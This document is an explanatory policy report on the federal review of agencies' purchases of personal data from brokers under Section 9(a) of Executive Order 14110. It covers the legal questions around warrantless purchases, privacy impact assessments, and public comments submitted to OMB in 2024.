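# The review of federal data purchases under Section 9 of Executive Order 14110

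## What agencies buy and what Section 9(a) ordered

Section 9(a) of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on artificial intelligence, required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to find out what personal data federal agencies buy, examine how they handle it, and ask the public how to improve privacy reviews of government systems. OMB, the White House office that sets information and privacy policy for the agencies, published two requests for comment, in January and October 2024. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and no inventory of the purchases or final guidance on them is known to have been published.

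In the order, commercially available information (CAI) means, roughly, data about people, their devices or their locations that someone sells, leases or licenses. Much of what agencies buy is unremarkable. An advisory panel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2022), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, found contracts or proposals for a banking directory (the Treasury), a defense reference service (the Defense Department) and a tool for collecting and translating open-source data (the Coast Guard). Intelligence analysts at the Department of Homeland Security used Web of Science, a database of academic publications. They also used CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters product built largely on public records, to help confirm that they had the right person.

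Other purchases come much closer to surveillance. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought phone-location data from the companies Venntel and Babel Street, according to Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*. In 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published spreadsheets of raw data that CBP had bought from Venntel, containing hundreds of thousands of location points. The ACLU described these as a small fraction of what CBP could access.

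### How the data reaches an agency

A data broker is a company that collects personal data from many sources and sells or licenses it. Some of the data comes from public records, such as property deeds, bankruptcies and voter registrations. Some comes from shops, through loyalty cards and warranty forms, and some from tracking people across websites. Each source may provide only a few facts about a person, but the broker combines them into a profile. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pointed out in 2014 that brokers do not get this data directly from consumers, so most consumers do not know that brokers are collecting it.

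Location data comes from phone apps, such as weather, coupon or dating apps, that ask for permission to read the phone's position. Resch explains that brokers pay developers to include a software development kit, a small piece of code that sends out the phone's coordinates, in some cases even when the user does not have the app open. Apps also share location data through advertising. When an app has ad space to fill, an automated auction runs in milliseconds, and the request for bids may include the phone's advertising ID (a code that identifies the device to advertisers), its GPS coordinates and the name of the app. Companies that take part can keep this information even if they lose the auction.

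After that, the data may change hands several times. Aggregators combine data from many collectors. One of the largest, Gravy Analytics, owned Venntel, a main supplier to federal agencies. The FTC alleged that some of Gravy's suppliers had obtained data from other suppliers. An agency at the end of such a chain may have no practical way to learn which app a given data point came from or what the phone's owner agreed to.

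### Why a purchase can avoid a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In a criminal investigation, a search generally requires a warrant, which a judge may grant only on probable cause. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not protect information that people voluntarily give to a third party, such as the checks they give a bank or the numbers they dial through a phone company. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine.

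In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend the third-party doctrine to phone-location records. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's cell-site records from a wireless carrier without a warrant. These records show roughly where a phone was each time it connected to the network. The Court held that obtaining seven days of them was a search. It reasoned that they reveal far more than bank slips do, and that nobody really "shares" them, since people can hardly live without a phone and phones generate the records automatically.

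The police in *Carpenter* had compelled the carrier to hand over the records. An agency that pays a broker compels nobody, and agencies have relied on that difference. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress in January 2021 that it "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for buying or using commercial data for intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence panel took no position on the law but set out four theories that might support this view:

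- Some commercial data, such as a topographical map, involves nobody's privacy.
- Some data falls outside *Carpenter*, so the third-party doctrine still governs it.
- Intelligence collection may be a "special need" to which *Carpenter* does not apply.
- The seller may share the privacy interest with the person described, and so be able to consent to the sale alone, much as one occupant of a house can let the police in while the other is out.

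Unlike the "special need" theory, the consent theory would help a tax or immigration agency, and it fits a purchase best. Kerr (2021) also concluded in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* that the government may buy location data without a warrant.

Critics call this the data broker loophole. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, compared it to police who have no warrant and pay a landlord for the spare key. The comparison assumes the point in dispute. A tenant plainly keeps a right to privacy against the landlord, but the two sides disagree about whether a phone's owner keeps one after an app has passed the data on.

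The Supreme Court has since answered part of that question in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. Police had used a warrant to make Google identify phones that were within 150 meters of a Virginia credit union around the time of a robbery. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, and that users had chosen to give the data to Google. Six of the nine justices concluded that the police had conducted a search, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made it reasonable.

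None of the opinions deals with a purchase, and the majority's wording can support either side. The Supreme Court wrote in one place that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand the information", and in another when they "access" it. A buyer accesses data without demanding it. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that if people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on a phone, it makes little sense for them to lose it because the government paid. That seems a strong reply to anyone who relies on the third-party doctrine for location data, but it is a weaker reply to the consent theory, because the Court did not consider what a company may sell voluntarily.

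ICE has also claimed that location data raises no Fourth Amendment concern when it is tied to an advertising ID rather than a phone number. Laperruque and Ringrose call this claim spurious because buyers can trace the ID to a person. Brokers also sell many kinds of data other than location. Justice Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, wrote that Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments still fall squarely within the third-party doctrine, though he doubted that the distinction would last. Resch notes that no court appears to have ruled directly on purchases of location data. Because agencies buy in secret, few people are in a position to challenge the purchases in court.

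The Privacy Act of 1974 fills little of the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Considerations for Federal Privacy Policy* (2024) explains that the Act's protections center on records that an agency maintains, and that a private company is not an agency. But an agency that loads a purchased file into its own system and looks people up by name needs authority to collect the data, must publish a notice, and generally may not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. If its staff log in to a broker's database instead, most of the data stays with the company, and it is unclear what recourse the Act gives a person whose entry there is wrong.

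### What the intelligence panel found

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, commissioned the panel's report, which is dated January 27, 2022. Her office declassified it in June 2023. It covers only the intelligence agencies, but it is still the most detailed account of federal data buying written by people who received classified briefings on it.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence panel had no doubt that commercially available information (CAI) was useful. The agencies told it that they would be at a significant disadvantage without information that foreign governments can also buy. But the panel thought that the agencies' rules, which treated most CAI as publicly available and therefore not very sensitive, relied on outdated assumptions. When President Reagan issued the basic order on intelligence in 1981, people could ask for an unlisted number and usually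 stay out of the newspaper. CAI now covers nearly everyone, the panel wrote, and includes information that the government could once have obtained, if at all, only by targeting a particular person. An agency could use it to identify everybody at a protest. The government would never have been allowed to make people carry tracking devices, but smartphones had produced the same result without government involvement.

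The DIA received worldwide phone-location data in which the vendor had not separated American points from foreign ones. The agency sorted the American points into a separate database. Staff could query it only with approval from the agency's lawyers, compliance office and senior leadership, though they did not need a judge's approval. The agency had granted permission five times in two and a half years.

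The panel's finding most relevant to Section 9(a) was that the intelligence agencies did not clearly understand what they were buying. It first recommended cataloging the data across all 18 agencies. Earlier attempts to do this by working back through procurement had failed, so the panel advised the agencies to track how data moved through their systems and how staff used it, as well as checking contracts. It then recommended common standards for buying and using CAI, and more precise guidance on sensitive data. Twenty-one months later, Section 9(a) gave OMB tasks similar to the panel's first two recommendations for the rest of the government, but excluded the national security uses that the panel had studied.

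### From a location trail to a name

President Biden placed the review in an order on AI because AI makes it easier to collect and use personal information and to draw inferences from it. An inference here is a conclusion about a person, such as identity, health or religion, drawn from data that does not state it. Suppose an agency buys a file with no names in it, only advertising IDs, coordinates and times. Software could then proceed as follows:

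1. It groups one device's points by place and hour. The place where the phone rests on most nights is probably its owner's home.
2. It looks up that address in property records or a people-search product and gets one name, or a few. If several adults live there, the place where the phone spends its weekdays may show which of them owns it.
3. It compares the remaining stops with a map of businesses and finds 40 minutes at a cancer clinic, and another 40 minutes two weeks later.
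4. It attaches a conclusion to the name: this person probably has cancer.

Until the last step, the software only joins facts that are for sale or on public record. The last step, the diagnosis, is a guess, because the phone's owner may work at the clinic or may have driven a parent there. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that a single stop at a doctor's office does not identify the reason for the visit. The Supreme Court answered that short stretches of data can still expose trips that people regard as private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist.

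People managed most of this without advanced AI. In 2019 journalists at the *New York Times* examined more than 50 billion location pings, with no names attached, from over 12 million phones. They began identifying people within minutes, and they followed President Trump's movements through a member of his Secret Service detail. In the *Chatrie* investigation, police examined location trails from nine phones while Google was still withholding the names, and three of the trails showed trips to places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

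AI reduces the labor involved, because software can run the same steps on every phone in the file and repeat them with each new delivery, while an analyst has to choose whom to follow. In 2026, Senator Ron Wyden similarly called the purchases particularly dangerous because AI can comb through so much private information, according to Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance*. Bought data can also be used to train AI models, a use the intelligence panel mentioned.

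### The four clauses

All four clauses of Section 9(a) were addressed to the Director of OMB. They had the force of a president's instruction to a subordinate, which a later president can withdraw. None of them prohibited or limited purchases.

**Clause (i)** required the Director to "evaluate and take steps to identify" the CAI that agencies procure, particularly CAI containing personally identifiable information (PII). PII is information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, alone or combined with other linkable information. The clause expressly includes data from brokers and data that agencies obtain and process indirectly through vendors. The Director was to do this "in appropriate agency inventory and reporting processes", which suggests adding to lists that agencies already kept, though the clause names none. It sets no deadline and does not require the Director to publish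 anything. "Take steps to identify" is also a weaker requirement than "identify", so a Director who made an honest attempt but produced an incomplete list would arguably have complied.

Clause (ii) required the Director to evaluate agencies' standards and procedures for handling CAI that contains PII, from collection through sharing to disposal, in consultation with the Federal Privacy Council and the Interagency Council on Statistical Policy. The evaluation was meant "to inform potential guidance to agencies". The clause also set no deadline, and the word "potential" meant that OMB could finish the evaluation without issuing any guidance.

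**Clause (iii)** contains the only deadline in Section 9(a). Within 180 days, or by April 27, 2024, the Director had to issue a request for information (RFI), which is a published, nonbinding request for public comments. The RFI had to cover OMB's guidance on the privacy provisions of the E-Government Act of 2002, particularly how privacy impact assessments (PIAs), the written analyses of how federal systems handle personal information, could reduce risks more effectively, including risks that AI makes worse. The clause does not mention CAI, so Section 9(a) set no deadline for the work on data purchases.

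The order gave this task to OMB, which had to consult the Attorney General and the President's science and economic advisers. The Record's *Biden AI order could lead to reforms in how federal agencies work* instead attributed it to the Attorney General, and the Congressional Research Service attributed it to the two advisers.

**Clause (iv)** required the Director to take "such steps as are necessary and appropriate" to advance the actions and strategy that came out of the RFI. New guidance, another RFI or a consultation with other agencies would each count. The clause left the choice to OMB and set no deadline.

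Sections 9(b) and 9(c) gave other agencies tasks involving privacy-enhancing technologies, such as methods for sharing information about a group without exposing its members.

### Which data and which agencies

Under Section 3(f) of the order, CAI is any data about a person or a group of people, or about their devices or locations, that is available and sold, leased or licensed to the public, companies or governments. The intelligence panel excluded products sold exclusively to governments and considered only data that the general public can buy, but it also counted data that is not about people, such as maps and company records.

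Four cases show where the order's definition leads.

A web page that an agency copies itself is not CAI if nobody sells its contents, however personal they may be. If a company gathers the same pages and licenses the collection, the collection is CAI. If an agency copies for free what a broker also sells, the information might meet the definition, but clause (i) would probably not cover it because the agency has not "procured" it in the ordinary sense.

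Police pay to search license-plate databases, in which a company's cameras have recorded plates with times and places. This is licensed data about people's locations, so it is CAI under the order. It is very likely PII as well, because a plate number can be traced to an owner. If the company sells only to police, the database is still CAI but falls outside the panel's study. Laperruque and Ringrose regard it as an open question after *Chatrie* whether such searches need a warrant.

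A vendor's risk score built on broker data is itself information about a person that the vendor licenses, and Section 9(a)'s phrase "procured and processed indirectly through vendors" covers the underlying data. But the contract may describe a software service, and the agency may never see the inputs. The Congressional Research Service thought it unclear whether OMB's evaluation would require agencies to disclose where their commercially available information came from. Without that disclosure, an inventory could list the score and omit the data behind it.

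Some agencies, such as the FBI, use commercially available information (CAI) in both criminal investigations and intelligence work. Clauses (i) and (ii) of Section 9(a) exclude CAI "when it is used for the purposes of national security", so the exclusion depends on the use, not on the buyer or the type of data. On the most natural reading, the FBI would have to report a location dataset that its agents search in a robbery case, even if its counterterrorism staff search it too. But the order does not define "purposes of national security", and Section 9(a) has no rule for mixed uses, so an agency could have read the exclusion broadly and left out the whole dataset.

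The order's definition of "agency" also excludes independent regulatory agencies, such as the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It does not cover state and local police, who buy from brokers too.

### What privacy advocates expected in November 2023

The provision surprised privacy specialists, and those The Record interviewed in the weeks after the order welcomed it. "There's never been a government-wide accounting like this," said John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. He expected "very revealing" reports from the agencies on what they bought, from whom, and how they had used or abused it. He thought the findings would strengthen the case for strict limits. Cody Venzke of the ACLU said much of the data was so personal that law enforcement should need a warrant or other judicial oversight to get it. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy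 and Technology pointed out that the instructions on CAI were not limited to data used for AI, so they could apply broadly. He also thought transparency alone would help, either through public pressure or by pushing Congress to legislate.

Jain was right about the scope, since clauses (i) and (ii) apply whether or not an agency uses AI. The text gave less support to Davisson's and Jain's hopes that the public, or at least Congress, would see the results, because Section 9(a) left OMB free to keep them inside the government.

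## Privacy impact assessments and the January 2024 request for comment

The only task in Section 9(a) with a deadline concerned privacy impact assessments (PIAs). Congress created them in Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002. An agency must conduct one before it develops or buys information technology that collects, maintains or disseminates information in identifiable form. It must also conduct one before starting a new electronic collection that asks ten or more people outside the government the same questions. "Information in identifiable form" is roughly what OMB now calls PII.

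### What a PIA contains and who approves it

Under Section 208, a PIA must address:

- what information the agency will collect
- why it is collecting it
- how it intends to use it
- with whom it will share it
- what notice or chance to consent people will have
- how it will secure the information
- whether it is creating a "system of records" under the Privacy Act, meaning files that staff search by name or another personal identifier

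Congress left the details to OMB. Joshua Bolten (2003), then its director, supplied them in *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act*, a memorandum known as M-03-22. The memorandum added a requirement that a PIA identify the choices the agency made as a result of the assessment. The agency must also analyze alternatives and explain its final design for a major system, but it may use a checklist for a routine database.

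M-03-22 calls for program staff to work on the PIA with specialists in technology, security, records and privacy. The chief information officer, or someone else the agency head chooses, then approves it. The approver cannot be the official buying the system or the one who conducted the assessment. Circular A-130, which OMB revised in 2016, also requires the agency's senior privacy official to work closely with the people running the program.

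The agency should start the PIA when it begins to develop the system. Circular A-130 calls the PIA a "living document" that the agency must update whenever changes alter the privacy risks. The agency must write the PIA in plain language and post it online, unless posting it would raise security concerns or reveal classified or sensitive information. M-03-22 defines "sensitive" broadly enough to include information that could damage a law enforcement effort or a company's competitive interests. It also exempts national security systems, minor changes, and systems that the agency has already assessed in a similar way from the PIA requirement.

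### Bought databases and the query exception

While OMB was drafting the memorandum, Peter Swire, OMB's chief privacy counselor under President Clinton, urged the office to cover agencies' use of private companies' databases. "It seems to me that's where the action is," he said, according to Nextgov's *Privacy laws may not cover key systems* (2003).

M-03-22 covers the subject in two sentences. An agency needs a PIA when it "systematically" incorporates databases of identifiable information, bought or obtained from commercial or public sources, into its existing systems, but not for "merely querying" such a source ad hoc with "existing technology". The memorandum defines neither "systematically" nor "ad hoc".

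To take a hypothetical example that is not OMB's, an agency would need a PIA if it loaded a broker's file of names, addresses and phone numbers into its own case system, which is the situation the rule describes. If the file held only advertising IDs and coordinates, the agency would have a weak argument for skipping the PIA on the grounds that it does not intend to identify anyone. M-03-22 also covers an "identifying number or code", and under Section 208 it is enough that someone could reasonably infer a person's identity.

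If an analyst logs in to the broker's portal, looks up one person and reads the result, that is an ad hoc query and does not trigger a PIA. It is less clear whether the subscription does. By paying for the portal, the agency has arguably procured technology that disseminates identifiable information, and Section 208 itself requires a PIA for that. But the exception for ad hoc queries would lose much of its use if every subscription needed a PIA.

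Finally, suppose the agency gives an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, access to the same portal. Overnight, the agent looks up 5,000 people on a list and flags 60 for investigation. Each look-up is a query, and if the agent saves only the flags, the agency has never incorporated the broker's database. On that reading, the agency needs no PIA. But a programmed run through a list hardly seems ad hoc, and a newly installed agent may not be "existing technology". M-03-22 also requires a PIA when new technology, such as software that gives access to several data stores, significantly changes how an agency manages identifiable information in an existing system. That description fits the agent fairly well, except that these records are in the broker's system.

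The case for requiring a PIA seems stronger, especially if the agency bought the agent for this purpose or lets it save what it reads. But the text does not settle whether one is required, and the agency makes that decision first. Circular A-130 is broader and covers an agency that merely "uses" technology to handle PII. But it ties that duty to Section 208, and OMB was still quoting the query exception as current in January 2024.

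### What OMB asked

OMB's request for information (RFI) appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on January 30, about three months before the April 27 deadline for issuing it. Comments were due on April 1. OMB said that the comments would inform any updates to its guidance but that it would not respond to individual submissions.

OMB asked 11 questions. The first three were about how PIAs could better reduce risk, what other models OMB should consider, and how agencies could avoid duplicating other assessments. Questions 4 to 6 were about why people read PIAs, how agencies could make them easier to find and understand, and how more people could learn of them. Question 7 was about AI, question 8 about commercially available information (CAI), and question 9 about other new technology. In the last two, OMB invited suggestions on consistency and anything else.

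In question 7, OMB asked which privacy risks agencies should consider when they train, evaluate or use AI, and what guidance would help. It gave inferences, consent and re-identification as examples. The list of required contents that Congress wrote for privacy impact assessments in 2002 does not cover these risks well. An agency can describe the information it collects, but if it buys a finished model, it may not know whose data the developer used for training. A description of what the agency collects may also leave out the system's inferences, such as a prediction that someone will commit fraud. Consent is difficult too, because a person whose data came through a broker may never have dealt with the agency.

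Because of re-identification, a file may become PII only after an agency has bought it. M-03-22 already requires a PIA when an agency makes anonymous information identifiable, but someone at the agency has to notice the change.

Question 8 went beyond what the order required, since the order's clause on the RFI did not mention CAI. OMB asked what role PIAs should play in how agencies "identify and report on" their use of CAI that contains PII. The wording resembles the order's separate instruction to identify what agencies buy, which suggests that OMB was considering PIAs as one way to do so. OMB also asked about risks specific to CAI. It then quoted the rule on purchased databases, including the query exception, and asked what it should change.

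### What the commenters proposed

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) gave the most direct answer on purchases. EPIC wanted OMB to require a PIA before any purchase of CAI, even if the data contained no traditional PII. If a paid subscription counts as a purchase, this requirement would remove most of the query exception. The PIA would name the vendor and address whether the agency would need a warrant to collect the same information directly. EPIC argued that an agency that would need a warrant should not buy the data to avoid getting one.

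The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, wanted agencies to disclose the commercial sources they routinely consult. It thought disclosure was even more important when an agency keeps no copy of the data, as is often the case with a portal. It also proposed that agencies buy data only if people have opted in, the data carries a collection date, and independent tests show it is at least 98% accurate. These conditions would probably exclude much of what brokers sell.

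The World Privacy Forum also described a way around any rule that depends on PII. A company could analyze personal data and tell an agency only which classes of people are most likely to commit fraud. The agency would receive no PII but might still treat people differently because of the analysis.

The group wanted every PIA to state whether the agency, its contractors or its data vendors used AI, and wanted agencies to revise the PIA before adding any new use of AI. It argued that a single assessment is not enough because a model's performance can deteriorate as the data it encounters differs more from its training data.

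EPIC wanted a PIA for every purchase or use of AI, regular testing, and a government-wide limit on privacy risk above which agencies could not use a system. It argued that buying a model trained on personal data is itself a collection of that data. That seems too broad as a general rule, because some models reveal personal information from their training, as EPIC pointed out, but others may not. EPIC's better, narrower legal argument is that Section 208 already covers an AI system that an agency buys to process personal data, because the federal definition of information technology includes software and services.

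The Future of Privacy Forum's *Request for Information* (2024) focused on AI and did not discuss the query exception. The group wanted PIAs to cover discrimination as well, partly because inaccurate or biased commercial data, such as credit reports, disproportionately affects low-income people and people of color. It also wanted PIAs to separate the duties of the company that develops a tool from those of the agency that uses it. The developer knows how it trained the tool, and the agency knows what decisions it will influence.

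### Missing, late and vague assessments

Nearly all the evidence that agencies were neglecting PIAs came from EPIC. Its most relevant example was a September 2023 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, which found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had collected sensitive location data from commercial sources without first putting in place the PIAs that the existing rule required. These were among the purchases that worried privacy advocates most.

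EPIC gave other examples of missing assessments. In 2021 it sued the Postal Inspection Service for failing to produce a PIA for a program that monitored protesters with facial recognition and social media tools. It also obtained FBI emails from 2012 indicating that the bureau needed a PIA for its license-plate readers and had drafted one. A later lawsuit produced hundreds of pages of FBI documents, but not the PIA. The FBI may have finished it, but it was not available to the public.

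EPIC's example of a late assessment was the one for ICE's program for monitoring immigrants outside detention, which ran for nearly 20 years without its own PIA despite using ankle monitors and facial recognition. ICE had maintained that an existing PIA for another system covered the program. The assessment ICE published in 2023 referred to the contractor only as the "ATD Servicer", although EPIC knew the company to be BI Industries. EPIC thought the name mattered because the company's history affects the risk that it will misuse or fail to delete data.

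An advocacy group chose these cases, so they cannot show how common the failures were. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed agencies more broadly in 2022. Only 6 of 24 agencies told GAO that they "always" began PIAs early enough to influence a system's design, according to EPIC. The other 18 may have done so often, but the statute requires a PIA before development or procurement every time.

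The World Privacy Forum offered evidence of a different problem, that few people read privacy notices. It counted 487 documents mentioning the Privacy Act in the *Federal Register* in a year, and said that most such notices drew little or no response and that agencies typically ignored the group's own comments. It also praised one PIA, on body-worn cameras at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, as thorough and informative. The Future of Privacy Forum gave no examples of missing, late or vague PIAs.

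### Would better PIAs change what agencies buy?

A PIA can disclose a purchase without preventing it. Section 208 sets no standard that a system must meet. Circular A-130 tells agencies to reduce privacy risks to "an acceptable level", which leaves them a lot of discretion.

EPIC replied that a PIA should work like an environmental impact statement, which makes an agency consider alternatives before it starts to build. An early assessment might lead an agency to buy less data or keep it for less time, and publication helps outsiders ask questions. EPIC used ICE's 2020 PIA on facial recognition to write a records request, then sued and obtained thousands of pages. This is evidence that PIAs help the public find things out, but not that they stop purchases. Outsiders also have little power to enforce the PIA requirement, since courts have generally held that EPIC lacks standing to demand one.

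EPIC's warrant question would go further by requiring agencies to state what they would need to collect the data directly, which avoids the dispute over whether buying data counts as a search. OMB could probably require agencies to answer it, since Section 208 lets OMB specify what a PIA contains. It is much more doubtful that this power would let OMB forbid the purchase. EPIC wrote, about AI, that formal restrictions and explicit prohibitions were also necessary.

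Another objection is that PIAs would duplicate the AI impact assessments that OMB was introducing at the same time. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) warned that the new assessments and inventories of AI uses would complicate an already crowded system. It considered the inventories even less consistent and thorough than PIAs.

The Future of Privacy Forum proposed that an AI assessment incorporate an up-to-date PIA by reference and omit whatever the PIA already covers. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for its fundamental rights assessments. The World Privacy Forum wanted privacy and AI officials to work jointly where their assessments overlap. These are good ways to reduce paperwork, but they depend on the agency already having a current and detailed PIA. There is also a risk that an agency could cite a thin AI assessment as a reason to skip the PIA, because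 M-03-22 exempts systems that have already had a similar evaluation.

### No revised guidance

OMB asked about purchased data again in a second RFI in October 2024, but it does not appear to have published any revision of its PIA guidance in response to the first. The Federal Privacy Council's *OMB Guidance Overview*, whose latest entry is from November 2025, still includes M-03-22 and lists no replacement. The *Privacy Act Resources* page of the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service also still listed the memorandum in April 2026.

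Many of the problems raised in question 7 also remain. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of experts named re-identification and inferences from combined data among the main privacy risks of AI. GAO found that OMB's AI guidance did not specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider. The experts also said agencies were unsure how much public engagement a PIA for an AI system requires, so they might conduct PIAs inconsistently or start using the technology before dealing with its privacy problems. GAO recommended that OMB update its guidance or help agencies share information. OMB did not comment on the draft report.

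## The October 2024 request for comment on purchased data

OMB published its second request for information (RFI) on October 16, 2024, nearly a year after the order, and accepted public comments until December 16. Section 9(a) had not required this one. OMB issued it to help identify the commercially available information (CAI) that agencies buy and evaluate how they handle it, the two tasks that had no deadline. The RFI's 14 questions are the fullest public record of what OMB was considering.

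### What OMB saw as the problem

In the October notice, OMB wrote that CAI supports many agency missions when agencies use it responsibly, though it gave no examples. It was more specific about the risks, writing that the volume and sensitivity of the personally identifiable information in some CAI can make it hard to follow the usual privacy principles, such as collecting no more than necessary and involving people in how their information is used. An agency that designs its own form can leave out questions it does not need, and the person who fills in the form at least knows what the agency is asking, but a purchased file contains whatever the vendor put in it.

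OMB based part of its case on a White House roundtable on data brokers in August 2023, two months before the order. Participants described how brokers acquire people's detailed location and health data, "often without their knowledge or consent". They also warned that AI let brokers infer more about people's "lifestyles, desires, and weaknesses", and that the demand for data to develop AI encouraged brokers to collect more.

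Revesz, the OMB official who signed the RFI, wrote in an accompanying post that federal rules already called for transparency, data minimization, and a chance for people to see and amend their records. He wrote that purchases raised the question of whether agencies needed to do more to apply these rules, but he did not say the rules had failed. Like the order, the RFI excluded CAI used for national security.

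### Inventories and periodic reports

In question 7, OMB asked whether agencies should keep "comprehensive inventories" of CAI containing PII, whether to publish them, and what to withhold. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) wanted each inventory to list the data's source, cost, fields and uses, along with the legal authority under which it was first collected, the agency's legal reasoning for buying it, and any checks on its accuracy. It also wanted OMB to set a standard format and consider putting all the inventories in one place.

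The legal reasoning might be the most revealing item in an inventory. The public knows how the Defense Intelligence Agency read *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's 2018 phone-location decision, because the agency told Congress. An inventory would show how every agency that buys similar data justifies doing so.

Withholding some entries could be justified, because if an agency names its location vendor, a smuggler might work out which apps to delete. But agencies could overuse such an exception, and the Project On Government Oversight (2024), a watchdog group, warned that unnecessary classification could hide the scale of federal purchases. A classified annex for Congress, which other commenters proposed for annual reports, would be a reasonable compromise. A complete list would be harder to achieve, since the intelligence agencies had already tried and failed to compile one from procurement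 records.

The periodic reports in question 8 could show what an agency did over a year, unlike an inventory, which lists what it has. The Project On Government Oversight wanted annual reports to congressional committees covering total spending, each contract and its recipient, and how the agency used the data and any tools for analyzing it. The Center for Democracy & Technology would add security breaches and any source an agency had dropped for poor quality, so that other agencies could stop using it too.

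It also called for agencies to explain why they had not obtained the data from another agency instead. This could save money and reduce payments to brokers, but it would also encourage agencies to share personal data with each other, which creates its own privacy risks.

Outsiders can already estimate some of the spending. According to EPIC's *Joint Comment Regarding OMB’s Request for Information on Executive Branch Agency Handling* (2024), written with the Brennan Center for Justice, Demand Progress and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), Immigration and Customs Enforcement spent almost $2.8 billion on data brokers' services from 2008 to 2021. But this total does not show how many people the data covered, how often staff searched it, or whether the searches led to anything. Congress would therefore learn more from reports on use than from reports on spending alone.

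### Notice and correction

In question 6, OMB asked whether agencies should tell people when CAI informs a decision about them, such as whether they qualify for a federal benefit, and how people could seek corrections before the decision is made. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted agencies to show people the data early in the process, for example on a dashboard or a pre-filled form, and give them a way to amend it. If a person corrects an error in a credit report after an agency has copied the report, the agency will rely on the error unless it updates its copy.

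The World Privacy Forum made a more modest proposal that whenever an agency used CAI in a decision about someone, it should record exactly what information it used and which vendor supplied it. People could then obtain that record by requesting their files under the Privacy Act. This would be easier to run, but it would help only people who thought to ask, and often only after the decision.

Advance notice suits a benefits application better than a criminal investigation, where it would warn the suspect. It can also help an impostor when an agency uses the data to check identity. If a thief applies in someone else's name and gives the wrong former address, a form pre-filled from the broker's file would supply the right one. The agency could instead tell the applicant which item did not match and accept another proof of identity.

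If an agency corrected an error in its copy of a record, the broker's copy would still contain the error, and the broker might sell that record to another agency. OMB raised this problem in question 12, where it asked whether contracts should require vendors to let people see and dispute their records.

### Purpose, AI and searches at a vendor

In question 9, OMB asked whether the rules should depend on what an agency uses the data for. Under such rules, a disaster agency might be allowed to use purchased addresses to find people after a flood but not to pass the addresses to immigration officers.

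Limiting purchased data to its original purpose is difficult because the data remains useful for others. The Project On Government Oversight pointed out that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had bought location data covering millions of Americans to study travel and compliance with COVID-19 stay-at-home orders. Similar data could show who attended a protest. Individual employees can also ignore the purpose. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that a Customs and Border Protection (CBP) employee had used commercial data to track coworkers, and that the department's policies did not provide for supervisors to review officers' searches. Enforcing a purpose limit would require search logs and someone to check them.

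OMB also asked whether putting CAI into an AI system changes the risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought it did, because AI makes it easier to match records across datasets, which produces more inferences and more false matches. The Leadership Conference's *Response to OMB Request for Information* (2024), from a coalition of more than 240 civil rights organizations, focused on discrimination. The coalition wanted agencies to examine how vendors collect data and whom the data represents, test the data for bias before using it to build models, and audit their practices regularly.

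The World Privacy Forum again objected to rules limited to PII, this time citing a National Institutes of Health research program that aimed to collect a million biological specimens. After consulting tribes, the agency acknowledged that someone might trace specimens to a tribal group even without names. The same problem can also arise with commercial data when a broker removes names from a file and sells the rest.

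Question 10 included the choice between keeping a copy of the data and searching it at a vendor. The Center for Democracy & Technology saw one advantage in searching at the vendor, which is that the information is more likely to be current. Searching there also leaves the agency with no bulk copy to lose in a breach or search again for another purpose. But because of the query exception for privacy impact assessments (PIAs), an agency that switched to searching through a vendor subscription might disclose less to the public, unless OMB narrowed the exception.

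### Contract terms and vendor standards

In question 12, OMB asked whether contracts should require vendors to identify their sources, demonstrate the quality of their data and attest that they comply with the law. The joint comment called for a ban on nondisclosure clauses that hide the source of data used by law enforcement. Two other groups proposed ways to vet the vendors themselves.

The Federation of American Scientists (2024) wanted to use FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Before an agency bought from a vendor, the vendor would have to document:

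- where the data came from and who owns it
- whether people explicitly agreed to its sale to the government or others
- whether they can opt out or have it deleted
- how the vendor and its contractors protect it
- for use in AI, which datasets the vendor combined and how it removed identities

The group borrowed much of this list from Ag Data Transparent, a voluntary certification for companies that handle farm data. An outside administrator checks each company's answers against its contracts. The group would make FedRAMP approval mandatory. For purchases outside FedRAMP and for existing projects, it wanted PIAs to name the vendor and source and to be updated at least every three years.

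The World Privacy Forum was more concerned with accuracy. It wanted OMB to bring together vendors, consumer representatives and government buyers to write standards under Circular A-119, OMB's policy on voluntary consensus standards. Governments could then refuse to buy from vendors that did not comply. The group thought this would need no new law, because vendors could not afford to lose so much business. It cited the Food and Drug Administration, which recognizes more than 1,000 such standards for medical devices.

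Personal data may be harder to test than a medical device, since there is no master list of correct addresses, but an auditor could check a sample. A bigger concern is that vendors would help write the standards and, under the proposal, fund the organization that enforced them. They might settle for a standard well below the 98% accuracy that the World Privacy Forum wanted in its earlier comments on PIAs.

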